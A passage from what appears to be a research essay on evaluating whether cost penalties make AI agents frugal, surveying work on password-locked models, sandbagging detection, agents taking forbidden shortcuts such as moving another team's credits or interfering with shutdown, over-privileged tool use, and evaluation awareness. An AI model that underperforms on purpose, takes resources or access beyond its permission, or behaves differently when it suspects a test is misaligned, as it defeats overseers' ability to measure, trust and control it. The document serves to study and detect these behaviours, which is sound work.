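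Developers rarely publish the prompts they used for penalty training. An outside tester can still define a population of prompts, based for instance on those customers actually send, but won't know whether it includes the features that accompanied the penalty. Developers have the training prompts, but if they vary the budget wording in training and then test with the same wordings, they learn only that the agent handles forms it has already seen. They need to set aside some wordings and positions before training starts and test with those.

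## Checking that the agent can use more resources

An agent that makes ten calls under every wording and layout has shown restraint only if it could have done better with more calls. A capable agent might raise its success rate from 70% to 80% by making thirty. But if an agent's success rate would stay at 70% however many calls it made, it loses nothing by stopping at ten.

Researchers use *elicitation* to mean prompting, demonstrating or fine-tuning to find out what a model can do. They distinguish what a model can do from its *propensity*, which is what it tends to choose when it has several options. Counting an agent's calls when nothing is charged measures its propensity, so showing that the agent is frugal also requires measuring whether it can use more resources.

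### Three kinds of incapacity

Suppose the twenty extra calls help because they let the agent trace the claims in its draft answer to their original sources. An agent might fail to do this for any of three reasons.

- It can't carry out the strategy. It starts tracing claims, but it writes poor queries or forgets which claim it was checking, and the answer gets no better.
- It never learned that the strategy exists. It can write good queries and compare documents, but after ten searches it has an answer and it doesn't think of checking.
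- It knows the strategy but misjudges its value. It considers tracing the claims, expects almost no improvement, and stops.

Misjudgment of this kind is common. Zeng and colleagues estimated how often a model could solve each mathematics question without tools by sampling 1,024 answers. When given tools, Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions it nearly always got right without them, yet Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no calls on questions they almost never got right. Zeng and colleagues think the models wrongly believed they had already solved those questions.

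An agent that misjudges the value of a strategy can still use it, so telling the agent how much the extra calls would gain should lead it to make more of them. An agent that holds back regardless of the gain should still stop at ten calls.

### How a penalty can create the gap

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the agent tries. Suppose that attempts with thirty calls would succeed 95% of the time after a lot of practice. With a penalty of 0.01 per call, they would then return 0.65, which is more than the 0.60 from ten calls. Early in training, though, the agent succeeds 50% of the time with ten calls and 55% with thirty. The returns are 0.40 and 0.25, so the algorithm makes long attempts rarer. The agent stops practising them and never gets good enough at them to reach the 0.65 return. Without the penalty, long attempts would have scored slightly higher from the start,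 and the agent would have kept making them.

Chen and colleagues warn that penalties can reduce exploration, especially if they are strong early in training, when they may produce agents that avoid tools altogether. They did not measure this directly. When they varied the strength of their own penalty, a moderate one improved accuracy and very large ones lowered it. That fits the warning, but the heavily penalised agents may have been able to use the tools and still not used them.

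Their remedy is to go easy on questions that the agent can't yet solve. A correct attempt has its reward multiplied by

d + (1 − d) × e^(−β(c − m))

where d is the share of attempts at the question that failed, c is the number of calls in this attempt, m is the fewest calls in any correct attempt, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, a single extra call takes about 8% off the reward if the agent solved the question in 2 of 16 attempts, and about 55% if it solved it in 14. For roughly the first 25 training steps, while the agent was still inaccurate, performance was similar whatever the value of β.

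Chen and colleagues also run at least 2 of the 16 attempts without tools, so that the algorithm can detect whether the tools were needed. A developer worried about the agent exploring too little could instead reserve a few attempts for heavy, unpenalised tool use.

The danger is probably greatest for skills the agent has not yet learned. In one variant of Zavidnyi and colleagues' length-limit training, a model kept its ability to reason at length after 300 training steps without practice. But a model that first encounters a tool under a penalty has no earlier skill with that tool to retain.

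### Checks in rising order of strength

An experimenter should run ability checks on copies of the agent, because a prompt or demonstration that leads the agent to use many resources would spoil a test of what it does unprompted. The table gives the success rates to expect from four idealised agents, all of which make ten calls when told only that calls are free.

| Treatment | Holds back | Misjudges the value | Doesn't know the strategy | Can't carry it out |
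|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told that calls are free | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Also told that thirty calls raise success by ten points | 70% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Told to make thirty calls | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Told to make thirty calls and how to use them | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned briefly on thirty-call attempts | 80%, quickly | 80%, quickly | 80%, quickly | Slow rise, if any |

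**Instructing the agent to make more calls** takes almost no effort. If success rises from 70% to 80%, the agent can use the extra calls, and it makes ten calls elsewhere by choice or misjudgment. If it ignores the instruction, the test doesn't show whether it can use more calls. If it obeys and success stays at 70%, it may not know what to do with them.

An experimenter can describe the strategy to the agent, but must decide how much help to give. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well, where a reasonable prompt doesn't itself provide the capability. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. Telling the agent to "trace each claim to its source"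 is like asking for a professional translation, but listing the exact queries to run is closer to supplying the dictionary. Under this definition, an experimenter can almost never prove that a capability is absent, because someone may later find a prompt that works.

The prompt can include a complete thirty-call attempt at a different question, which can show things that a description leaves out, such as how to keep notes along the way. An agent that needed only the description had the component skills and lacked the idea, while one that needed the demonstration may have picked up part of the skill from the prompt.

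**Start partway through.** The experimenter gives the agent the first twenty calls of a successful attempt by the matched control and lets it continue. An agent that now reaches 80% can exploit what a long search turns up, so its trouble lies in getting that far. One that still fails probably can't combine the evidence. The record has to stop before the answer appears in it, and a second run that makes the agent answer at once will show how much of the success came from the record alone. (Forced continuation, the check that Zavidnyi and colleagues used, restarts a model from its own finished answer, so it supplies no good work to build on.)

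The experimenter can also run the agent many times as usual and look for rare long attempts. If 1% of attempts use thirty calls, about 300 independent runs give a 95% chance of seeing one. A few successful long attempts are good evidence that the agent can use more resources, because no added prompt could have supplied the ability. However, agents tend to search longest on the hardest questions, so long attempts will look useless unless the experimenter compares them with short attempts at the same question.

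The experimenter fine-tunes a copy of the agent on a few good thirty-call attempts and counts how many it needs before success rises. That number means little without a control that never had the skill and is trained on the same examples in the same way. Such a control is hard to find for web search because every language model has read a great deal about searching. An invented tool would allow a cleaner comparison. The agent would learn to use it freely before the penalty began, and the control would never see it used at length.

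### What password-locked models have shown

Fine-tuning comes last in the sequence because researchers have the best evidence that it works. That evidence comes from models that experimenters had deliberately given hidden abilities.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Without the password, a *password-locked* model looks incompetent, but the experimenter knows that it has the skill and how well it can perform. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without the password, on tasks that included writing code, finding bugs in code, solving math problems and answering multiple-choice questions.

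On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Demonstrations from one subject usually recovered performance in others too, even when each subject had its own password. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from a mediocre model, performance often stayed well below what the password produced.

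Reinforcement learning was less dependable. It recovered most of the coding ability, but it worked poorly in mathematics when the model had learned to imitate a very weak mathematician, because the locked model then produced hardly any good solutions to reinforce. A model locked into emitting random tokens produced none. An agent that has stopped making long attempts because of the penalty would present the same problem. It could stay at ten calls even after further training without the penalty, and that would not prove that it lacks the skill to use more.

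The locks may also be unrealistically easy to open, since Greenblatt and colleagues added them by fine-tuning at the end of training. To check, they trained small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the beginning. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples, but still not many. They also caution that a real model's hidden ability may be less prominent than one that somebody has just trained into it.

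Later studies mostly concern *sandbagging*, in which a model performs below its ability on a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set two teams against each other. One prepared five models, some of them password-locked, and the other had to find the locked ones. With transcripts, prompting and measurements of the models' internal activity, but no training, the searchers classified one model of the five correctly. Once they could fine-tune, they got two right. Prompting proved unreliable, while a single correct demonstration of the test task brought out the full performance of every locked model. (The searchers ran out of time to try it on one of them, and the researchers confirmed that result afterwards.)

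By 2026 there were alternatives that act on a model's internal activity. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) shift one internal coordinate towards its value in an honest reference. Across eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94–101% of the gap between locked and honest performance, about as much as fine-tuning. Accuracy stayed low until the coordinate passed a threshold near the honest value, which explains why smaller shifts often fail.

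Fine-tuning is still the usual benchmark. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes it as a strong approach and the most widely adopted one.

None of this work studies frugal agents. A password-locked model is deliberately trained to give worse answers when the password is missing, whereas a penalty-trained agent stops early, and nobody designed its limits. But researchers could use the same method by training an agent to make thirty useful calls when it sees a password and ten when it doesn't, then testing which of the checks above get it to make thirty calls without the password. If a check fails on this agent, which is known to have the skill, the same result on a penalty-trained agent can't show that the skill is missing. Nobody appears to have built a password-locked agent of this kind.

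### Does fine-tuning reveal the skill or teach it?

One objection to fine-tuning is that it can also teach a model new skills. If an agent reaches 80% after training on fifty long attempts, it may have learned from them the ability that the experimenter claims it already had.

Taylor and colleagues' results give the objection some support. The searchers used only one demonstration per task to avoid teaching, yet one unlocked model gained ten percentage points on graduate-level science questions, and a smaller reference model gained ten on a set of reasoning problems. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. One locked model gained about 35 points on a computer-security task where the password added only 13, so about 22 of those points can't be ability that the lock was hiding.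 The searchers also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score, which favours lucky results.

A low number of examples therefore isn't enough. Transfer to other tasks looks like a better criterion, since a model can't easily learn a skill from a demonstration that doesn't contain it, but models without a lock can also show transfer, and locked models don't always show it. A broadly locked model that trained on one science transcript gained 17 points on the security task and 41 on tic-tac-toe. However, the reference model, which had no lock, also improved on reasoning problems after training on a coding transcript, and the model that was locked only on the security task gained nothing there from training on other tasks.

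Le and colleagues have a stronger case of transfer. They fitted their internal adjustment on grade-school science questions, and it brought out hazardous knowledge that the model had been withholding and couldn't have learned from those questions. As a related precaution, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability* looks for components that release the hidden ability while hardly affecting an honest model's accuracy. However, Le and colleagues found different internal directions depending on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had made the model underperform, so a direction found in a password-locked model may have no effect on a penalty-trained agent.

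Learning speed offers another way to separate the two. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a hidden skill and a missing one can look identical before training, and that more data can improve performance in both cases. They propose measuring how much usable information the model absorbs from the examples:

excess description length = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

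Each ℓ is the model's error, in bits, on an example just before it trains on that example. L is the trained model's average error on new examples. The result is large if the model needed many examples to reach its final level of error.

Suppose two agents both start at 5 bits of error and finish at 1 over ten examples. The first drops to 1 after a single example, so its errors add up to 14 bits. Subtracting the final error of 1 bit for each of the ten examples leaves 4 bits absorbed. The second improves gradually, with errors of 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. These add up to 30, so it has absorbed 20 bits. The first agent seems only to have needed to be told which of its existing skills to use, while the second probably had to learn something.

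Donoway and colleagues support this with theory and toy models, in which each example of a skill with several necessary parts helps more as the model gets closer to learning all the parts. They also warn that a model learning a new answer format, such as "The answer is X" instead of "X", improves sharply at first without becoming more capable. The first few demonstrations might likewise teach an agent only that long attempts are welcome. Measuring the agent's success on new questions, rather than how closely it imitates the demonstrations, avoids much of this confusion.

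A sham treatment would also help, because any fine-tuning can apparently restore a little of a locked model's hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on the weak model's own answers and found, to their surprise, that accuracy rose slightly on two of four tasks. An experimenter should therefore train one more copy of the agent on the same number of ten-call attempts and subtract any gain that copy shows.

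### Spending without benefiting

Fine-tuning can make an agent look able to use more resources when it isn't. Simply telling it to use more can do the same if the experimenter only counts calls. An agent told to make thirty calls may repeat one query thirty times, which shows that it can make the calls but not that it can make good use of them.

The number of calls an agent makes is a poor guide to how much they help, even when the agent isn't required to make them. In one comparison by Chen and colleagues, two versions of a 7-billion-parameter agent made almost the same number of calls (1.99 and 2.03 per question) on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several documents. The version that had learned from example solutions before reinforcement learning scored 54.1, while the version that had skipped that stage scored 32.7. Zeng and colleagues tested ReTool-32B, a model trained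 with tools, on problems it usually got wrong without them. It made 2.9 calls per problem, but its accuracy was 12.2% with tools and 13.0% without.

The experimenter therefore has to show that the agent succeeds more often when it makes more calls. A placebo run can confirm that the results of those calls cause the improvement. The agent makes thirty calls as instructed, but from the eleventh onwards it receives results for a different question. If it does as well as it did with real results, any improvement came from something other than the extra results, such as writing more reasoning between searches. Misleading results could also lower the agent's success rate, so a further run should return empty results instead.

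If an agent is told to search more and its success rate stays flat, that is also weak evidence that it can't benefit from more searches. It may be padding its count to satisfy the instruction, yet be able to search well when it has a reason to. The experimenter should go on to the description and the demonstration before concluding that the agent can't benefit.

### Fewer calls or worse calls

When an agent gains less from a tool than its control does, it may be calling the tool too rarely or using it badly. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how to separate the two problems. They trained two models that answer questions about images and can crop and enlarge part of a picture. The reward depended only on the answer, with no penalty for tool calls. At regular points in training, they tested each model with and without the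 tool.

A *gain* is a question that the model gets wrong without the tool and right with it, and a *harm* is the reverse. Ma and colleagues count separately the cases in which the model called the tool and those in which it merely had the tool available. The gain from calling is then a product:

gain from calls = share of questions failed without the tool × chance of calling on those × chance that the call leads to a correct answer

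Making calls on few of the questions it fails unaided suggests that an agent is reluctant, while a low success rate on those calls suggests that it lacks skill. Suppose a penalty-trained agent and its control both fail 40% of questions unaided. If the control makes calls on 75% of those questions and half of the calls succeed, it gains 15 percentage points. If the penalty-trained agent makes calls on only 25% with the same success rate, it gains 5 points, and the whole shortfall comes from calling less. If it makes calls on 75% but only a sixth succeed, it also gains 5 points, but the shortfall comes from lack of skill.

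In Ma and colleagues' main experiment, the harm from having the tool available fell steadily, while the gain from it levelled off or declined. The models mainly learned not to be misled by the tool, and more than 70% of the overall change in accuracy also appeared without it.

Harm from tool calls can also fall because the agent makes fewer calls. In a variant where the older model, Qwen2.5-VL, trained without access to the tool, it nearly stopped calling, so both the harm and the gain from calls fell almost to zero. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool raised calls, gain and harm together. A penalty might have the same effect as training without the tool, though this is a guess because Ma and colleagues didn't train with a penalty. A developer who sees fewer harmful calls should therefore check whether the helpful ones have fallen too.

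The factors can overstate a reluctant agent's ability, because the agent chooses when to call and may call only where success is likely. The experimenter can correct for this by making both agents call on the same randomly chosen questions.

### When incapacity and restraint coexist

Ma and colleagues also examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL had failed without the tool both before and after training. On three of the test sets, the model still got 370 of these wrong when the tool was available. It hadn't called the tool in 271 cases. The researchers inspected 100 of those and judged that it should have called the tool in 82. In the other 99 of the 370 cases, the model called the tool but cropped the wrong region (52 cases), misread a correct crop (37), or still couldn't make out the target (10).

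Extrapolated to all 370 failures, those figures suggest that missed calls account for about 60% and poor use of the tool for about 24%. But the model crops the wrong region so often that it might have failed many of the 82 missed-call questions even if it had called the tool. Making it call the tool on those questions would show how many it would then get right, and giving it the correct crop would show how many it could have answered if it had known where to look.

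The same approach can separate the causes of a penalty-trained agent's shortfall. Suppose the agent succeeds 70% of the time in the uncharged environment and its matched control succeeds 80%. The agent reaches 74% when told to make thirty calls, and 77% when also given the control's search results for the later calls. Four of the ten points then come from holding back or misjudging the value of more calls, three from searching badly, and three from something neither treatment fixes, such as combining the evidence poorly. Only the first four points can be due to restraint, and telling the agent the true gain from more calls would show how many of them are due to misjudgment.

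If an agent can't use thirty calls, a test also can't show whether it would choose not to. But teaching it with thirty-call demonstrations may remove the reluctance that the experimenter wants to measure. One way to avoid this is to train the agent on long attempts only when the prompt asks for an exhaustive search, and on its own ten-call attempts otherwise. If it can then reach 80% when asked, the experimenter can test it without the request. Because this training also rewards stopping at ten calls when the prompt doesn't ask for more, the matched control needs the same training, with the control's own ordinary attempts in place of the ten-call ones.

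## Offering free resources in unfamiliar tasks

To test whether a penalty on tool calls also makes an agent less acquisitive, an experimenter can leave idle machines, unspent credits or an administrator's account within reach in a held-out environment (one that differs from every training environment) and record what the agent takes. Counting tool calls shows only how much of a familiar resource the agent uses on familiar tasks.

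| Resource | What the agent finds | What counts as taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Spare compute | A scheduler that lists eight idle machines | Reserving any of them |
| Credits | An account page with 500 unallocated credits | Moving them to its own project |
| Wider access | A tool that opens the whole company workspace, next to one that reads only the calendar | Using the wider tool |
| Longer run time | A setting that extends the session from one hour to eight | Changing the setting |

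The environment has to make clear that the resource is free and that nobody else needs it. Otherwise, an agent might hold back because it infers that using the resource has a cost.

### Using less and taking less

An agent has to use up some tokens and calls to finish a task. Taking a resource, by contrast, adds to what the agent controls, often in a single step, and the agent may never use it. For example, an agent could finish a job in four calls but use one of them to reserve a thousand hours of computing time.

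A penalty on calls may even encourage agents to acquire resources. Suppose a job takes eight calls with narrow tools and three with an administrator's account. At 0.01 per call, the penalty is 0.08 with the narrow tools and 0.03 with the account. If the reward penalises nothing else, training favours the account. Lamb and colleagues' agents made a similar substitution on a small scale by packing several API calls into each step.

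The penalty could instead teach a general restraint that covers both calls and acquisitions. An experimenter can test this by making the same offers to a penalty-trained agent and its matched control. Suppose the control makes 30 calls and reserves a spare machine in 60% of runs, while the penalty-trained agent makes 10 calls. If the penalty-trained agent reserves a machine in 30% of runs, its restraint extends to computing time. If it reserves one in 60%, the penalty has affected only its calls. If it reserves one in 80%, it may be taking machines to save calls. The experimenter can check this by offering some machines that reduce the number of calls a job needs and others that only improve the result.

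This comparison shows whether penalty training changes resource acquisition. An outside evaluator who has only call counts needs to know instead whether agents that make fewer calls also tend to take fewer resources. To test this, the experimenter trains many agents from one base model, using several penalty strengths and random seeds, and plots each agent's saving in calls, measured without a budget cue, against how often it takes free resources. Comparing unrelated models would be misleading, because a weak model may make few calls and also fail to notice the offers. The experimenter could also penalise acquisition during training and then count calls. If each penalty reduced both behaviours, that would be better evidence of a shared disposition than a correlation alone.

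### Usefulness, permission and necessity

An agent's decision to take a free resource should depend on whether the resource helps, whether the rules allow it, and whether the task is possible without it. A necessary resource always helps, which leaves six of the eight combinations to test.

| | Doesn't help | Helps, but the task is possible without it | The task is impossible without it |
|---|---|---|---|
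| Permitted | Taking it is accumulation for no purpose | Declining it gives up a better result | Declining it means failing |
| Forbidden | Taking it breaks a rule for nothing | Taking it breaks a rule for a better result | Obeying the rule means failing |

The best evidence of frugality comes from resources that are permitted and helpful but not necessary. An agent that declines a forbidden resource may only be obeying the rule, and one that declines a useless resource gives up nothing. If a penalty-trained agent declines a permitted resource that it needs to complete the task, it is too frugal. Taking useless resources is hoarding, and if a control agent does this, a penalty that stopped it would be an improvement that didn't lower the agent's success.

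### Instrumental Choices

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) presents a benchmark built around these factors. It gives an agent a computer terminal and one of seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud credits, and the agent can move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In others, it can submit a computing job under a higher-priority account, or interfere with the planned shutdown of its machine so it can keep working.

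Each job has eight variants. The researchers ran ten models from seven developers three times on every variant of every job, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program inspected the resulting files and services to check whether the agent had taken the shortcut. Agents took it in 86 runs, or 5.1%, including two cases the researchers added by hand.

| Rule on the shortcut | What else differs from the baseline | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
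|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Nothing (baseline) | 4 |
| Forbidden | The agent is under observation | 6 |
| Vague | Nothing | 14 |
| Forbidden | The stakes are critical | 4 |
| Forbidden | The stakes are critical and existential | 3 |
| Permitted | Nothing | 17 |
| Permitted | The shortcut doesn't help | 1 |
| Forbidden | The official route is blocked | 37 |

(The paper gives the counts for the baseline and the blocked route. The others follow from its reported differences and total.)

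Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate of shortcut use by 15.7 percentage points. Permitting the shortcut raised it by 6.2 points. Two of the variants permit the shortcut and differ only in whether it helps. Agents took it in about 8% of runs when it was useful and 0.5% when it wasn't, so they showed almost no tendency to take things for their own sake. Shortcut use varied widely between models. Two Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut.

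The run records also suggest that agents took shortcuts to get the job done. Three AI models reviewed the 86 cases and confirmed in 83 that the agent took a shortcut aimed at completing the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official procedure first. When the official route was blocked in the credits job, GLM-5.1 transferred the missing 500 credits from another team and noted that finance could reconcile the accounts later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the job unfinished.

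The study had no penalty-trained group and no matched control, so it can't show whether penalties make agents less acquisitive. With some changes, other researchers could use its measure of acquisition to compare two such groups.

First, the permitted shortcut would need to be more useful. When the official route was open, agents completed the job by that route in 95.7% of runs, so a shortcut could add very little. Ignoring it under those conditions is weak evidence of restraint. A better test would use jobs that agents complete 70% of the time without the free resource and 80% of the time with it. It would also include a resource that is both permitted and necessary, which the benchmark lacks.

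A more attractive offer would also make differences easier to detect. If the control takes a resource in 8% of runs and the penalty-trained agent in 4%, an experimenter needs about 550 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 60% and 30%, about 40 runs of each are enough. Both figures assume independent runs, and repeated attempts at a few tasks aren't fully independent. Money shouldn't be the main obstacle, since Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues put the cost of repeating their whole experiment at around $300.

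The agent also needs an acceptable way to stop. Without one, an agent that is mostly trying not to fail can look acquisitive. In a rerun of the blocked variant on three jobs, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When they could complete the job by reporting that they were blocked, shortcuts fell to 4 of 18. A reminder of the policy and a more explicit rule in the prompt each had the same effect.

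Finally, automatic scoring needs checking by hand. In two of the three cases that the review didn't confirm, the program had apparently counted a command that read a file as an attempt to change it. When a condition produces only one case in 210 runs, a couple of such errors could reverse a conclusion.

### Collecting after the need has gone

Unlike these language models, small game-playing agents have hoarded. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. It earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in the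 on-screen display of its inventory.

In a grid game by Shah and colleagues, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Picking up a shield lets it destroy a monster. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. It often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. Another agent, trained on 100-step episodes, had experienced the game with no monsters left. It behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes, and once the monsters were destroyed, it picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

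In both games, gathering a resource was useful throughout training, and the agents kept gathering it when it no longer was. Penalty training might produce the opposite habit, with agents still saving calls after the charge is removed. The shield result suggests that a developer who doesn't want this should include uncharged episodes in training. The analogy is limited because these agents learned only from one game, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about scarcity and surplus.

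In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent's restraint disappeared as its skill improved. The agent earned a point for each tree it chopped down, and trees grew back faster when more remained. At first it was too clumsy to chop down many. As it improved, it cleared nearly the whole grid and earned almost nothing for a long period, until it learned to leave some trees standing. Someone testing it early on would have found that it took little, but only because it lacked skill that it was about to gain through further training.

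### Wider access than the job needs

Language models take more than they need when taking more requires no extra effort. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 scenarios for *When Lower Privileges Suffice* in which an agent can choose among six tools. All six are authorised and can do the job, but three grant wider powers than it requires, such as access to a user's email and files to answer a question about the calendar. Two AI judges and then human reviewers checked that the narrower tools were sufficient.

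Six of the eleven models used a wide tool before trying all the narrow ones in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. These rates are much higher than the 0.5% for useless shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*, probably because the wide tools accomplish the job. An agent has to pick some tool anyway, so picking the wide one adds no step.

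Failures made the problem worse. The researchers sometimes made the narrow tools fail for temporary reasons, such as a connection error. GPT-5.2 chose a wide tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. An agent that has just seen two narrow tools fail may think it needs a wide one, even when a third narrow tool would work. Whether a wide tool counts as necessary in these experiments therefore depends partly on what the agent has reason to believe, so experimenters should report refusals and errors as part of the condition.

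Yang and colleagues also found that general safety training did not reliably lead models to choose the narrowest sufficient tool. Training aimed directly at that choice substantially reduced unnecessary use of wide tools. Safety training differs from penalty training, so the result doesn't settle whether frugality with calls would carry over. But it gives reason to doubt that one kind of restraint brings others with it, and it suggests that developers who want agents to take less access should train for that directly.

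### The test itself as a cue

Even without any mention of a budget, a task still contains signs that it is a test. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. A penalty-trained agent could treat these signs as a budget cue. If every training episode was both graded and charged, the agent may expect a charge whenever it sees signs of grading. It might then decline free machines in every experiment but take them in a customer's workspace. Comparing it with the matched control doesn't solve the problem, because the control never learned to associate grading with a charge.

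In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to scheme, meaning not to pursue unintended goals covertly, and tested them in situations held out from the training. They also edited the models' written reasoning to study their awareness of being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), adding or removing reasoning about being in an evaluation changed how often the models acted covertly. A model can therefore do well in unfamiliar situations partly because those situations still look like tests.

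*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a 2026 OpenAI post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, examined how this awareness grew during a stretch of reinforcement learning that went into the model o3 before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training had used such tests. Its reasoning about graders and monitors also increased more broadly, including in tests of engineering skill. Penalty-trained agents and their controls also learn from graded attempts, so both may become more alert to grading, possibly to different degrees.

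Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model can correctly conclude that it is in a test and be wrong about which behaviour the test rewards. Two agents that both recognise a test might therefore act differently. One might decline a free machine because it expects credit for restraint, while another takes it because it expects credit only for the result.

The evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to voice this awareness. In some cases, the model then took more misaligned actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. By contrast, Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted or deleted statements of awareness in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their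 answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. An experimenter therefore can't use an estimate of the effect from another model.

An agent's output doesn't reliably show what the agent has recognised. Donnelly and colleagues report figures from the UK AI Security Institute on how often Claude Opus recognised evaluations. Asked afterwards whether an interaction had been an evaluation, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and version 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% in version 4.5 to 2.3% in version 4.6.

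Examining a model's internal activity can't yet reliably show whether it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open-weight models distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. But the models showed no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of their written answers to test prompts, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. The signal may also reflect differences in style, since the tests came from published question sets and the conversations from real users.

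Donnelly and colleagues tested methods for detecting, from a model's internal activity, whether it recognises that it is being evaluated. To have a known answer to check against, they trained a 27-billion-parameter model to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to keep any mention of evaluations out of its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried detected this recognition reliably.

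### Realistic tasks and matched wordings

Experimenters who can't reliably measure test awareness can try to give the agent less reason to suspect a test. *Instrumental Choices* presents its dilemmas through policies, logs and schedules, and no prompt points to the shortcut. A search of the readable text from its 1,680 runs found 11 clear statements of test awareness. In ten of those runs the agent took no shortcut, and in one Gemini Pro wrote, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." The search could not detect awareness that was unstated or appeared only in encrypted reasoning. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are short and have no live users or irreversible consequences, so a capable model may still have reason to suspect a test.

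A test of free resources can use the same approach and put the offer in a scheduler's listing instead of the prompt. But an agent that makes 10 calls will open fewer files than a control that makes 30, so it may never see the offer, and the experimenter would mistake its ignorance for restraint. Counting only the runs in which an agent saw the offer would not fix this, because the two agents' remaining runs would be selected differently. It is better to put the offer in a file that every agent must read to do the job.

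Experimenters can also compare prompts that look equally like a test and differ only in the fact under study. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) applies this method to the choice between tools with narrow and wide privileges. Labels stating each tool's privileges reduced premature use of wide tools in every model that showed a measurable rate of it. Irrelevant information in the same format did not, so the reduction came from the labels' content rather than the extra text. An experiment on free resources could include the notice "These machines are idle and free to use" in some runs and "These machines are in the Dublin data centre" in others. If an agent takes more machines with the first notice than with the second, the presence of a notice can't explain the difference.

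Even when the wording matches, the agent may be more suspicious of one version than the other. Schoen and Nitishinskaya used a test in which o3 learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. In a second version of the test, scoring below the same threshold would block deployment. Signs of evaluation awareness increased significantly during training in the first version only. A useful free machine might similarly look more like bait than a useless one. If agents declined the useful machine out of suspicion, the experiment would underestimate how much usefulness affects what they take.

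An experimenter can measure the influence of perceived testing by describing the same job as a graded evaluation in some runs and as live work for a customer in others. If the penalty-trained agent takes more free resources in the live version, and the control doesn't, its restraint probably depends on the prospect of a grade. If its behaviour stays the same, the description may not have changed what it believed. For example, telling Donnelly and colleagues' model that it was in an evaluation raised the share of replies containing § from 5.0% to 94.3% on one set of harmful requests, but only from 0.2% to 0.4% in a set of agent scenarios. The symbol may be a worse indicator in long agent tasks, but a description that works in a single exchange still needs to be checked with an agent before an experimenter relies on it there.

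## Combining the tests in one experiment

Nobody appears to have combined removing the cue, changing the tasks, showing a cost in a new form and checking ability in one study with a matched control. The example below, whose call counts and success rates are all invented, shows how one experiment could do this. It continues the case of the agent that answers 70% of research questions correctly with ten tool calls and 80% with thirty.

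### Four training groups

Every agent starts from the same model and trains on the same web-research questions for the same number of updates. Each agent can make up to 200 calls, far more than any of them would make.

| Group | Reward | What the training prompts state about cost |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 for a correct answer | An equal mix of the three kinds of prompt below |
| Fixed statement | 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.01 per call | "A correct answer earns 100 points, and each tool call costs 1 point", always at the top |
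| Varied statements | The same | The same terms in changing words, positions and layouts |
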